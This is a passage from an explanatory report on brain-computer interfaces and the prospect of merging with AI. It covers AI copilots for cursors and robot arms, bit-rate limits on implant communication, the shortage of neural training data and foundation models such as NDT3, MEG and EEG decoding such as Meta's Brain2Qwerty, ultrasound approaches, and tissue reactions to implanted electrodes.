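Engineers at UCLA went further and built an AI "copilot" that helps carry out the user's action. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), they tested it with three people without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down. All four wore caps that recorded brain signals from the scalp, which are much weaker than those from an implant. In one task they moved a cursor to targets. In another they steered a robotic arm to move blocks to set places, while an AI with a camera located the blocks.

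The paralysed man hit cursor targets 3.9 times as fast with the copilot, and the others 2.1 times as fast, according to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The copilot also helped him move four blocks in about six and a half minutes, a task he couldn't complete without it.

According to the supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), the arm grasped or released automatically once it came within 2.54 centimetres of a block or a target, so the user only had to steer it to roughly the right place. When there was only one block to move, the paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The three other participants' successes rose from 25 to 63 out of 80 attempts. The camera could find every block, but the user had to indicate which one to move. In one trial with an earlier version of the software,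 the arm passed over the correct block and picked up the wrong one.

*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that systems that take over a whole movement can outperform direct control from the brain, but that users in an earlier study preferred to have more control themselves. Many people would probably give up that control to pick up a cup, because they care more about getting the cup than about the path of the arm. But when they speak, they often care about the details of what they say.

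Suppose an implant delivers one bit per second and its user wants to talk at a normal 150 words a minute. A ten-word sentence then takes four seconds and, at 40 bits per second of speech, contains about 160 bits. In that time the user can supply four bits, enough to choose one of 16 sentences, and the AI has to supply the other 156. Supplying all 160 bits would take the user two minutes and 40 seconds, a rate of just under four words a minute, which is in line with Angle's figure for implants inside blood vessels.

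With four bits, the user can only choose among 16 replies, all written by the AI. A reasonable test of whether the chosen message is the user's own is whether it would have been different if the user had meant something different. If a friend asks whether the user would like tea, 16 well-chosen replies will probably include the right one, and it seems fair to call that answer the user's own. But suppose a doctor asks what is wrong, and the user wants to explain that the pain started after a change of tablets and has moved to the left side. The closest reply on the list may be "I have been in a lot of pain." If the user picks that sentence, they have agreed to a message without being able to write their own.

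The same limit applies to Musk's hope of linking people more closely to an advanced AI. An AI that predicts 156 of 160 bits makes the conversation faster, but the person supplies only four of the bits.

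## The shortage of brain data for training decoders

A decoder has to learn from brain recordings, and recording single neurons requires putting electrodes into a brain. AI companies trained language models on text that millions of people had already written, but decoder developers have no similar supply of existing recordings. The data they collect from one person is also of limited use for the next.

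### Why one brain's recordings don't fit another

Two implants never sample the same neurons, even if surgeons put them in the same part of the cortex. In *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2025) give the example of an implant that records two noisy neurons, one that fires when the person moves left and another that fires when they move right. A decoder can learn from recordings of other brains that such neurons exist, but it can't identify which is which until the person has made some movements. An implant with a thousand electrodes poses the same problem on a much larger scale.

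Recordings from a single brain also change over time, because electrodes move slightly in the tissue, losing some neurons and picking up others. In *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time*, researchers gave six monkeys 96-channel implants in the motor cortex and recorded from them over periods of about 30 to 100 days. The monkeys performed their tasks about equally well throughout, but the recorded neurons changed greatly, and a decoder fitted on the first day became less accurate.

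People with implants have to calibrate repeatedly because of drift. Neuralink's participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week on this, mostly in daily sessions of around ten minutes, according to Łysoń's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026).

Most recordings also lack labels, meaning a record of what the person was trying to do at each moment. In the laboratory, a researcher can ask a paralysed participant to imagine closing a hand and pair the neural activity with that instruction. When a participant browses the web at home, hours of activity may be recorded with no instructions to pair with it. Labels also often differ between laboratories. One laboratory tracks a monkey's hand position, while another measures electrical activity in the arm muscles.

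### Training without labels

Self-supervised pretraining gets round the lack of labels by having a model fill in gaps in the recordings themselves, much as a language model learns by predicting words. A large model pretrained on many sessions or people, which developers then adapt to one user, is called a neural foundation model. Zhang and colleagues trained the network in their speech decoder like this:

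1. They counted the spikes on each electrode in every 20-millisecond interval and rescaled the counts to make different days comparable.
2. They joined neighbouring intervals into patches. A small layer specific to each person or monkey turned every patch into a token, a list of numbers in a format that the rest of the network could use for all of them.
3. They hid random stretches of tokens.
4. The network predicted the hidden activity from what remained, and the training program adjusted it to make the errors smaller.
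5. They then stopped hiding tokens and trained the network on labelled sentences, so that it learned to predict phonemes.

Hong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *UniBCI*, use a similar method and write the error in the fourth step as

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_j M_j\,\lVert \hat{x}_j - x_j \rVert^2}{\sum_j M_j}$$

where *x<sub>j</sub>* is the recorded activity in token *j*, *x̂<sub>j</sub>* is the model's prediction of it, and *M<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for a hidden token and 0 for any other. To make this number small, the model has to learn which neurons tend to fire together and how their activity develops over time. That knowledge helps with drift, because when one electrode goes quiet, the others still carry much of the same pattern.

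Zhang and colleagues pretrained a decoder on about 98 hours of recordings from people and 269 hours from monkeys making arm movements. Pretraining was one of several changes that cut the word error rate from 24.69% to 10.22% when a large language model decoded the neural activity directly.

Pretraining helped more with imagined speech, where labels were scarce. The two participants had supplied only 500 and 712 labelled sentences of imagined speech, compared with more than 10,000 each of attempted speech. But the pretraining data included recordings from the same two people, so the result is weaker evidence of transfer between brains than it looks.

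### What 2,000 hours of recordings achieved

Ye and colleagues tested more directly whether data from other brains helps. Their model, NDT3, has 350 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They pretrained it on about 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and, according to their presentation slides, six people.

NDT3 divides the electrodes into groups of 32 and turns each group's spike counts over 20 milliseconds into one token. This grouping lets a single model handle sessions with different numbers of neurons. *Towards a “universal translator” for neural dynamics at single-cell, single-spike resolution* describes an earlier model that could also handle such sessions. NDT3 predicts what comes next in a stream that mixes neural activity with movement, so it also learns from movement labels.

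The researchers adapted NDT3 to eight movement tasks, four performed by people and four by monkeys. On average, the pretrained model beat the same design trained from scratch when a task had less than about an hour and a half of data. With more data, this average advantage disappeared. Pretraining helped at every amount of data on some tasks, such as one in which a person controlled two cursors at once. It brought no clear benefit on another, in which a monkey reached for targets at its own pace. At the full model size, increasing the pretraining data from 200 to 2,000 hours produced no statistically significant improvement.

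A smaller experiment suggests why. The researchers trained a model on an hour and a half of data from one set of sessions, mainly with one monkey. Adding 200 hours from more than ten other monkeys didn't improve it, while adding 200 hours from the same monkey helped a little. Decoders in the main tests kept improving with more data from the task itself, so the recordings didn't lack signal. A likelier cause is what the researchers call sensor variability, where the same input channel corresponds to different neurons in different brains.

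Part of the problem lay in the model. When the researchers shifted the order of the electrodes in the input by 16 places, earlier sessions from the same monkey became about as unhelpful as sessions from a different one, even though the brain and electrodes were the same. A better design should handle a change in numbering, and AI researchers, human or artificial, could solve this problem without collecting new data. But a new user would still have to provide data from their own neurons to train the decoder.

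Hong and colleagues try to help their model, UniBCI, by attaching to each recording a short description of the species, brain region, task and session. UniBCI did better than earlier models on a range of tests. But its pretraining data came from macaques and mice, and about 110 of the roughly 264 hours came from one monkey playing a Pac-Man game. The only human test used 6.7 hours of recordings from one person making finger presses, so it is too early to say how much the method would help people with implants.

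### Neuralink's 50,000 hours

Neuralink has much more human data than any of these projects. By September 2025 its 12 participants had used their implants for over 15,000 hours in total, according to Asianet Newsable. About a year later the total had passed 50,000 hours, and in October 2026 the company announced that it had pretrained models on these recordings.

According to SecurityLab's *Рекорд мозга* (2026), the models searched for stable patterns in thousands of hours of recordings from each participant. Some participants could then cut calibration from about ten minutes a day to about ten minutes a week. Łysoń reports that some decoders stayed accurate for more than three weeks and in one experiment a participant could use a decoder calibrated about 20 months earlier.

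Six participants also set personal records for cursor control, and one reached 11.32 bits per second, up from Neuralink's previous record of 10.39. The company says this is faster than most people without disabilities. It also demonstrated a cursor that jumps to the target the user seems to have in mind, instead of travelling across the screen.

Pretraining reduced the calibration needed by much more than it increased speed, which rose by about 9%. This makes sense if pretraining mainly helps a decoder recognise the same intention after the signals have changed. *NeuroLens* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar benefit in recordings from mice and people. Pretraining on several days of data made decoding more stable in later sessions, and the model adapted quickly to neurons that weren't in its training data.

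Neuralink also wants to pool its participants' data into a common model of the motor cortex that would work for new users and new applications. So far, the pooled models haven't improved live use. This lack of improvement matters more for merging with AI than the cursor record does, because someone who has just received an implant has no past recordings of their own to train a decoder on.

### Billions of tokens from a few dozen brains

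By one measure, Neuralink has about as much data as the makers of an early large language model. Fifty thousand hours contain 180 million seconds, or 9 billion intervals of 20 milliseconds. The implant has more than 1,000 electrodes, according to Medical Design & Development's *Musk Says Neuralink Will Begin ‘High-Volume’ Production of Brain Implants*. In groups of 32, as in NDT3, that makes about 32 tokens per interval:

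$$50{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 50 \times 32 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{11}$$

This is about 290 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion for NDT3. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on roughly 300 billion tokens of text. Newer language models train on many trillions.

The comparison makes the brain data seem more useful than it is. Activity in one 20-millisecond interval is often much like activity in the one before, and many neurons don't fire at all in so short a time. More importantly, GPT-3 learned from a huge number of writers who shared a vocabulary. Neuralink has only a few dozen participants, and each of their implants samples a different set of neurons, which makes their data harder to combine.

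A simple formula from statistics shows why more hours from the same people can't make up for this. Suppose researchers want to estimate the average of some property of the motor cortex that differs between people. They record *n* people for *h* hours each, and the errors in different hours are independent. The variance of their estimate, which measures how far off it is likely to be, is

$$V = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nh}$$

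Here *σ<sub>b</sub>*<sup>2</sup> measures how much people differ from one another, and *σ<sub>w</sub>*<sup>2</sup> measures the noise in one hour of recording from one person. Suppose both equal 1, and 30 people supply 1,700 hours each. The first term is then about 0.033 and the second about 0.00002. Doubling the number of people would halve the variance, but doubling the hours from each person would change almost nothing. A decoder is far more complicated than an average, but the same problem arises with anything that varies from brain to brain.

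Data from more brains may still not be enough to improve decoders. Adding data from ten more monkeys did not help in the NDT3 experiment, and nobody has yet been able to try a thousand. For an existing user, more hours of their own data are still more likely to help.

The variety of tasks in the data also matters. Ye and colleagues adapted NDT3 to a monkey that pushed in eight directions, but gave the model examples of only three. For the other five, it mostly predicted directions close to those three. A much simpler decoder made imprecise predictions, but they were roughly in the right direction.

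In *RPNT*, Fang, Canfield and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of change in monkeys. They scored the decoder by the share of the variation in hand velocity it accounted for, so a score of 1 is perfect.

| What was new to the model | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, then adapted |
|---|---|---|
| A session with a familiar monkey | 0.965 | 0.980 |
| A monkey | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| A monkey doing a less familiar task | 0.836 | 0.852 |
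| A recording site in a familiar monkey | 0.636 | 0.661 |

The last row comes from a separate experiment with different electrodes, so its low scores may have other causes. In every row, pretraining helped only slightly. If a new site nearby in the motor areas of the same brain is this hard to decode, recordings of hand movement are unlikely to help much with decoding memories or plans.

### Ways round the shortage

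Animals can supply some of the missing data. Researchers can implant them without waiting for patients who need a device, and monkeys' motor cortex is similar enough to ours that Zhang and colleagues found their recordings worth including. Animals are useful for studying arm movements and how signals drift, but they can't provide data on the brain activity of someone searching for a word or planning a holiday.

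Another approach is to separate what a decoder learns about the brain from what it learns about behaviour. In *Scaling Neural Motor Decoding via Decoupled Behavioral Pretraining*, Lachi, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained part of their decoder on movements alone, which are easy to record. This part learned how a hand tends to continue a movement once it has started. A second part added neural activity when it was available. With the extra movement data, the decoder matched earlier models while using a third as many sessions that paired brain recordings with movement.

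The gains in accuracy were small. When monkeys reached for random targets, 6.5 extra hours of movement data raised the score from 0.750 to 0.761 with one type of network and from 0.760 to 0.773 with another. A simpler network scored 0.784 when the researchers trained and tuned it separately for every session. That tuning took 100 trials per session, so the pretrained decoder may still be more practical.

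Speech decoders already use language models, which are trained on text, to help make up for the shortage of brain data. But this approach has limited use for merging with AI. Researchers can film arm movements and collect text from websites, but they have no easy way to record a half-formed plan from outside the brain.

Synthetic data has a similar limit. Developers can add noise to real recordings, silence some electrodes or shuffle their order, which may train a decoder to handle kinds of variation the developers already understand. They can also train a model to generate new recordings. But the generated data can't reveal how a brain represents memories if that information was in neither the original recordings nor the developers' assumptions.

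An accurate simulation of the brain would be more useful, because it could produce as many labelled examples as needed. Transformative AI might help build one, but it would first need good measurements of how real neurons behave, so simulation moves much of the data problem to an earlier stage.

The most direct solution is to record from more people, such as patients having surgery for other conditions. Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film of electrodes that sits on the surface of the brain. In October 2026 it published an atlas based on more than 180 hours of recordings from 70 patients at twelve medical centres, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026). Precision's co-founder Benjamin Rapoport argues that a whole-brain interface is more fundamentally "a data milestone" than a hardware one.

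Precision sells the electrodes that would collect the data, so it has an interest in this view, but the atlas does cover more brains than Neuralink's trials. It contains only about two and a half hours of recordings per patient, and surface electrodes blend the signals of many neurons. The recordings are useful for learning how brains differ, but much too short for following one person's signals over months.

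### Better devices need data from more users

The number of people in Neuralink's trials rose from 12 in September 2025 to more than 30 in November 2026. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach 1,000 in about 2031. A thousand people using their implants for eight hours a day would produce almost 3 million hours of recordings a year, nearly 60 times what Neuralink had in October. Getting to the first thousand users is the slow part, and data would become plentiful quite quickly after that.

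Better decoders should help ease the data shortage. More patients may want an implant that needs ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day, and their recordings can improve the decoder further. Ordinary use can also supply some labels, since a click on a button usually shows where the user was trying to move the cursor. More capable AI could learn more from each hour of recordings and work out which tasks would be most informative for participants to try next.

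But most of this data would come from the parts of the brain that control movement and speech, because that is where implants can help people with paralysis. Fully merging with AI would need recordings of memory and planning from many other regions. Surgeons need a medical reason to put electrodes there, or healthy volunteers who accept the risk. Few healthy people are likely to volunteer until an implant offers them more than a phone does, and developers can't build such an implant without the data those volunteers would provide.

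AI could weaken this loop by making surgery safer or by finding medical uses for implants in other brain regions. Without advances like these, there would be plenty of data for decoding movement and speech but very little for decoding the rest of thought. Recording from outside the skull would avoid surgery altogether, but the signals are weaker and may not contain enough information.

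## Whether AI can read enough from outside the skull

A headset that could read thoughts would also let developers record from thousands of healthy people, which would ease the data shortage. AI has greatly improved decoding from outside the skull in the last few years, but Meta's leading system still gets more than a third of words wrong and needs a room-sized scanner.

### What each scanner measures

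Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp produced by the combined currents of very large numbers of neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of those currents with sensors in a helmet. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is less direct, because it detects the change in oxygen when active neurons receive more oxygen-rich blood. Functional ultrasound also measures blood flow, by bouncing sound off red blood cells.

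The table compares them with implanted electrodes. Most of its figures come from typical studies listed in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, and the ultrasound figures come from Zhang (2026), *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*.

| Method | Detail in space | Detail in time |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | Centimetres | About a thousandth of a second |
| MEG | Somewhat finer than EEG | About a thousandth of a second |
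| fMRI | Blocks 2.6 mm across, over much of the brain | One image every 2 seconds, each reflecting several seconds of activity |
| Functional ultrasound | About 0.1 mm | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Intracortical electrodes | Single neurons, in small patches of cortex | Less than a thousandth of a second |

fMRI is too slow to separate words. As *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* explains, every word the person hears within several seconds affects the same image. At a normal talking speed, five seconds contain about twelve words.

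EEG and MEG are fast enough to follow speech, but they blur the activity. Voltages and magnetic fields both fade with distance from the neurons, and fine patterns fade much faster than coarse ones. In a simplified model with flat layers of tissue, a pattern that repeats every *λ* millimetres along the cortex keeps only a share

$$A = e^{-2\pi d/\lambda}$$

of its strength at a distance of *d* millimetres. Suppose the sensor is 15 mm from the cortex. A pattern that repeats every 50 mm keeps about 15% of its strength, while one that repeats every 10 mm keeps less than a ten-thousandth. Averaging *n* recordings reduces random noise by a factor of √*n*, so it would take roughly 150 million repeats to make up for the loss of the finer pattern.

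The skull also distorts EEG signals because bone conducts electricity poorly and spreads the current sideways. MEG measures magnetic fields, which pass through bone almost unchanged. But most MEG sensors only work at very low temperatures, and the insulation this requires keeps them further from the brain than EEG electrodes on the scalp.

The startup Aleph argues in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that even millions of sensors wouldn't solve this problem. Aleph has an interest in making that claim because it is developing ultrasound as an alternative, but the physics supports the claim for fine detail. When a task depends on fine patterns, EEG and MEG decoders are limited by how little information reaches the sensors. Coarse patterns do reach them, and AI is quite good at using those.

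### Typing in a scanner

The second version of Meta's Brain2Qwerty came out in June 2026. For this version, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine volunteers with MEG for ten hours each (*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*). The volunteers heard a sentence, paused, then typed it without seeing the text, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. Together they typed about 22,000 sentences.

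*Text Without Typing* describes how the decoder works:

1. A neural network called the encoder turns the MEG signal into a string of likely characters.
2. A second network groups the characters into words and converts each group into a list of numbers, in the format that a language model uses for words.
3. Qwen3-4B, a small language model that the team fine-tuned for this task, takes the characters and the lists of numbers and writes a sentence.

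The 2025 version needed to know exactly when the person pressed each key. The new one works from the continuous signal and finds the characters itself. The Decoder gives error rates for three ways of decoding the new recordings:

| Method | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| Encoder with the type of language model used in 2025 | 43% | 26% |
| Full 2026 system | 39% | 31% |

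The full system gets more words right but more characters wrong. When the signal is too weak to identify a sentence, the language model tends to write a fluent one anyway. For the participant with the worst results, it produced "had she not fallen down the stairs" instead of "cars are not allowed on this road". The best participant had a word error rate of 22%, and 47% of that person's sentences contained at most one wrong word. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) describes that 47% as "more than half".

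In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 35 volunteers type short Spanish sentences from memory. Their decoder got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG, or 29% and 65% in the later journal version. The 2026 system's character error rate is no lower, but its task was harder because the sentences were much more varied and it wasn't given the timing of the keystrokes.

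Meta compares its 61% word accuracy with 8% for other non-invasive methods. The 8% seems to come from an earlier fMRI decoder, which was designed to reconstruct the gist of a story rather than its exact words, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

Implants that decode typing are a fairer comparison for the MEG system. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), two people with paralysis typed by attempting finger movements. One of them reached 22 words a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%, according to Mass General Brigham, and calibration took as few as 30 sentences. The MEG system's word error rate is about 24 times as high after ten hours of practice data.

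AI also did some of the research on Brain2Qwerty. The team asked three agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the error rate by editing the code and running experiments. The agents found several changes to the training that worked for every participant and beat a standard optimisation method. When the team gave them a more open-ended task, their code crashed most of the computing jobs. Stronger models would probably do better, and they can speed up decoding more than any other part of this work, but they would still depend on what the scanner recorded.

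### Checking that the words come from the brain

A language model can write a plausible sentence without any brain signal, so a good result needs a check on where the words came from. For Brain2Qwerty, the best check is the encoder's score without the large language model, which is 72% of characters correct. Chance was about 14% in the 2025 study.

In the 2025 study, the decoder's wrong characters tended to be close to the right ones on the keyboard, which makes sense if it was picking up finger movements. One volunteer meant to type "el beneficio supera los riesgos" but made many errors, typing the first two words as "ek benefucui". The decoder still produced the whole intended sentence, so its language model had corrected the volunteer's typing errors as well as errors in decoding the brain signal.

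Some other studies look much less impressive after such a check. In *The Semantic Bottleneck*, Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) tried to decode the meaning of whole sentences from 62 hours of MEG, all from one person listening to Sherlock Holmes stories. Their decoder scored 0.830 on a measure of similarity in meaning, and 0.819 when noise replaced the brain signal. An earlier method, which is given each word's start time, did much better than its noise control on a measure of matching words, scoring 0.190 against 0.072, but it still got 87% of words wrong.

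A flawed test can also let a decoder score well without using brain signals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, replaced MEG recordings with random noise of the same length, and a decoder still picked the right answer 66.3% of the time because it had learned to use the length of each recording. When they cut every recording to three seconds and made sure that no passage appeared in both training and testing, accuracy on noise fell almost to chance. With real MEG recordings from one dataset, the decoder still picked the right three seconds of audio 44% of the time, so those recordings did contain information about the audio. With a set of EEG recordings, accuracy was close to chance.

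Choosing from a list is also much easier than writing a sentence. *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026) reports 64% accuracy across four sets of recordings, meaning that the correct word was among the decoder's top ten guesses 64% of the time. Someone using it to talk would have to pick each word from a list of ten, and about a third of the time the right word wouldn't be on the list.

### Reading thoughts that nobody types

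Merging would require a headset to read more than finger movements. The best-known attempt to decode meaning used fMRI. In 2023, researchers in Texas scanned three people while each listened to 16 hours of stories, and used their brain activity to guide a language model's choice of words. When the participants later imagined telling a story, the decoder's output matched some of the meaning in their own accounts of what they had imagined. But an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that even after 16 hours of scanning, the decoder was not always accurate.

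Researchers have also used fMRI to reconstruct pictures that people are looking at. *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025) compares how much data different scanners need for this. To reach the same low score, the strongest fMRI scanner needed 57 image viewings, weaker ones needed between 123 and 522, MEG needed about 2,300, and EEG needed about 5,000. But each viewing takes longer with fMRI. Given the same scanning time, the weaker fMRI scanners did about as well as MEG and EEG.

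Inner speech is harder to decode than heard speech. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) describes a study in which a decoder used MEG recordings to identify three-second clips of speech, picking the right clip out of more than a thousand up to 41% of the time. In another study, accuracy for silent reading was only 30 to 40%, when chance was 20%. Most of the useful signal came from the visual cortex about 150 milliseconds after the word appeared, so the decoder was probably recognising what the word looked like. That wouldn't help decode a sentence someone makes up in their head.

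### How far more data could go

Meta's researchers think more data could close part of the gap with implants. Their encoder got roughly 50% of characters wrong with 20 hours of training data and 25% with 90 hours, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. They describe it as log-linear, meaning each doubling of the data removes about the same number of errors.

That trend can't continue for long. Going from 20 to 90 hours, a 4.5-fold increase, cut the error rate by 25 percentage points. Another 4.5-fold increase, to about 400 hours, would cut the remaining 25 and leave no errors. A more realistic assumption is that each 4.5-fold increase halves the error rate. The encoder would then get about 12% of characters wrong at 400 hours and 3% at 8,200 hours. At ten hours each, that would take 820 volunteers, which a large company could afford. But this projection rests on only two data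 points, and the error rate could level off long before 8,200 hours.

Data from different people is easier to combine when it is recorded outside the skull than when it comes from implants. For the median participant in Meta's study, training on all nine people gave a word error rate of 47.8%, compared with 66.5% for training on that person alone. This is probably because the sensors sit in similar places around everyone's head and pick up activity from large areas of the brain, whereas each implant records its own set of neurons. Pretraining can also reduce how much data each new user has to provide. *MEG-XL*, a model pretrained on two-and-a-half-minute stretches of MEG, needed about one hour of training data to match an ordinary decoder trained on 50 hours.

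Decoding also improves with more hours of recording from one person, with roughly logarithmic gains in *LibriBrain* (2025), the dataset that Landau and colleagues used. Averaging several recordings of the same speech sound also made it easier to identify, but doing this in conversation would be impractical because the user would have to think each sound several times.

The largest EEG experiment of this kind recorded one person reading aloud for 175 hours. The decoder identified the right segment out of 512 candidates 48.5% of the time, and accuracy was still rising with more data. With only three hours of data, accuracy fell almost to the level of earlier studies. The result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to silent thought, because reading aloud moves the facial muscles, and their electrical signals reach the same electrodes.

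Much larger EEG collections exist, mostly for tasks such as recognising sleep stages or seizures. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) tested models with up to 1.97 billion parameters and almost 80,000 hours of recordings. It estimates that performance peaks at around 22,000 hours for a medium-sized model and 40,000 for a larger one. More training sometimes made a model worse at useful tasks even while it got better at filling in missing EEG.

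Studies disagree about whether larger models or recordings from more people improve EEG decoding. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026) compared 30 pretrained models on 57 tasks and found that more data helped but more parameters did not consistently help. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models tended to rank higher. *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (2026) cites one study in which recording more people helped more than recording each person for longer, while the image-decoding study found no clear benefit from adding people. What helps probably depends on the task. None of these results suggests that EEG decoding will improve with scale as reliably as language models did.

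### A beanie with 100,000 sensors

The California startup Sabi is betting that AI can read enough from outside the skull to turn inner speech into text. In April 2026 it introduced a beanie that would do this using EEG, as Jungco (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley Startup Debuts Brain-Reading Wearable Beanie*. The beanie would have 70,000 to 100,000 sensors, compared with at most a couple of hundred in most EEG caps, according to Boing Boing's *A Silicon Valley startup wants to sell you a brain-reading beanie*. To train its model, Sabi has collected about 100,000 hours of recordings from 100 volunteers, twice as many hours as Neuralink had in October. Its launch speed of 30 words a minute is a target rather than a test result.

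The sensors are the weaker part of Sabi's plan. A thousand times as many sensors would reduce their own random noise about 32-fold at best, while fine patterns in the example above lose more than 99.99% of their strength before reaching the scalp. Extra sensors also wouldn't remove interference from the rest of the brain, which reaches all of them. The amount of data is more promising. If the volunteers contributed equally, each supplied about 1,000 hours, compared with 175 from the person who read aloud. If inner speech leaves a readable trace in EEG at all, Sabi has a better chance of finding it than anyone before. A convincing test would use sentences that the volunteers chose themselves, and compare the decoder's results on their EEG with its results on noise.

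### Ultrasound and gene therapy

Ultrasound offers much finer detail than EEG and covers more of the brain than an implant. Aleph estimates that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, whereas ultrasound could record a million separate points. However, the skull weakens and distorts sound. The best results so far come from scanning through areas where surgeons had removed bone or replaced it with a material that lets ultrasound through. Researchers have predicted monkeys' planned movements this way and detected activity in a man's brain while he played a video game.

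In June 2026 Aleph published a detailed 3D image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the intact skull. This is an advance in imaging, but it doesn't show what the person is thinking. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that another startup, Bridge Neurotech, has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound without surgery.

Even a perfect image of blood flow would be late, because blood flow takes one to two seconds to respond to neurons. Merge Labs wants to get round this kind of limit by combining ultrasound with gene therapy, which would give neurons new proteins that interact with sound. Some proteins can make a neuron fire when ultrasound reaches it, a technique called sonogenetics. Others could, in principle, change the echo when a neuron is active, so that the device could read the neuron more directly than through its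 blood supply. OpenAI backs Merge Labs partly because it expects AI to make sense of noisy signals.

Researchers have used sonogenetics to make neurons fire in mice. According to Zhang's review, two-way ultrasound systems are still at the proof-of-concept stage, and nobody yet knows whether years of exposure to ultrasound are safe. AI could help by designing better proteins and correcting for the way the skull distorts ultrasound. But such a device would replace surgery with a lasting genetic change to the user's neurons, which healthy people may not find any easier to accept.

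### Could a headset replace an implant?

A headset currently carries too little information. Meta's volunteers typed about one sentence every 15 seconds, including listening time. If a sentence has seven words, that is 28 words a minute, of which about 17 were read correctly from brain signals and 11 incorrectly. If each wrong word cancels a right one, as in the cursor test, the net rate is only about six words a minute. The volunteers were also moving their fingers, so an ordinary keyboard would have recorded what they typed almost perfectly.

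The most accurate methods are the least portable. Brain2Qwerty's scanner is very expensive and suited to hospitals rather than homes, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026). Meta says the new version can decode in real time, but The Decoder reports that it doesn't yet do so. Meta's tests showed that half as many sensors would work almost as well. Magnetic sensors that work at room temperature can also sit closer to the scalp and could lead to a portable helmet, so AI-assisted engineering could probably help most here. EEG is already portable, but its signals are worse.

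All these methods need a willing user. The Texas researchers found that their fMRI decoder worked only with people who cooperated during both training and use. This protects privacy, and someone who wants to merge with AI would presumably cooperate. But many of the people who need an interface most can't do the training task. The Next Web points out that Brain2Qwerty learns from typing, which people with severe paralysis can't do, so Meta would have to rebuild it around imagined movements.

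The last problem is sending information into the brain, since EEG, MEG and fMRI only record. Focused ultrasound can influence the brain through the skull. Neuroscience News' *Focused Ultrasound Calms Delusions in Schizophrenia* (October 2026) described patients whose delusions lessened after a single ten-minute session aimed at a region deep in the brain. That is impressive as a treatment, but it changes the state of a whole region and can't convey a sentence. Someone with a headset would still have to read or hear the AI's output. A two-way exchange needs much more precise access to neurons, and so far only electrodes inside the skull provide it in people.

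## AI and the search for electrodes that last in the brain

Putting an electrode into the brain injures the surrounding tissue, which keeps reacting for as long as the electrode stays there. An implant for merging with AI would have to survive this reaction for decades. AI can already help researchers invent and make new materials very quickly, but testing whether one lasts in a brain still takes months or years.

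### How brain tissue reacts to an implant

The foreign body response is the inflammation and scarring with which tissue reacts to an implant. He, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular Mechanisms of Foreign Body Responses to Neural Electrodes*, explain how it develops around an electrode, and animal studies supply most of the times:

1. The electrode cuts through neurons and small blood vessels on its way in. This breaches the blood–brain barrier, which normally keeps many proteins and immune cells in the blood out of the brain.
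2. Within minutes to hours, proteins from the blood and the fluid around the brain coat the electrode. From then on, immune cells react to this coating and not to the bare metal or plastic.
3. Microglia, the brain's own immune cells, stretch towards the electrode during the first 30 to 45 minutes. After six hours, half of those within 0.13 mm are changing into their active form, according to *Effects of central nervous system electrical stimulation on non-neuronal cells*. They can't swallow something so much bigger than themselves, and their failed attempts can keep the inflammation going.
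4. Astrocytes, which are star-shaped support cells, respond within a week, according to *Longitudinal changes in electrophysiology and widefield calcium imaging following electrode implantation*. In mice they had formed a sheath around the electrode by four weeks, although *PrismPlus*, which reports this, examined only one animal at each time point.
5. Later, neurons near the electrode die or lose some of their branches, and blood flows more slowly through the vessels around it. *Longitudinal multimodal assessment of neurodegeneration and vascular remodeling correlated with signal degradation* describes these changes in mice.

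The damage affects recordings because an intracortical electrode only picks up neurons within about 0.05 to 0.15 mm, according to *Transcriptomic analysis of the physiological responses to injuries*. The electrode can lose their signals if the nearest neurons die, or if a scar pushes them a tenth of a millimetre further away and their spikes become too faint to distinguish from noise. In the rats studied in *Advanced age is not a barrier to chronic intracortical single-unit recording*, electrodes that recorded no neurons in the final week had more astrocyte scarring within 0.1 mm of the tip.

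*Chronically Implanted Intracranial Electrodes* explains that when researchers make a stab wound in the brain and leave nothing in it, the inflammation gradually dies down. An electrode that stays in place keeps the inflammation going, partly because most electrodes are far stiffer than brain tissue and press against it with every breath and heartbeat.

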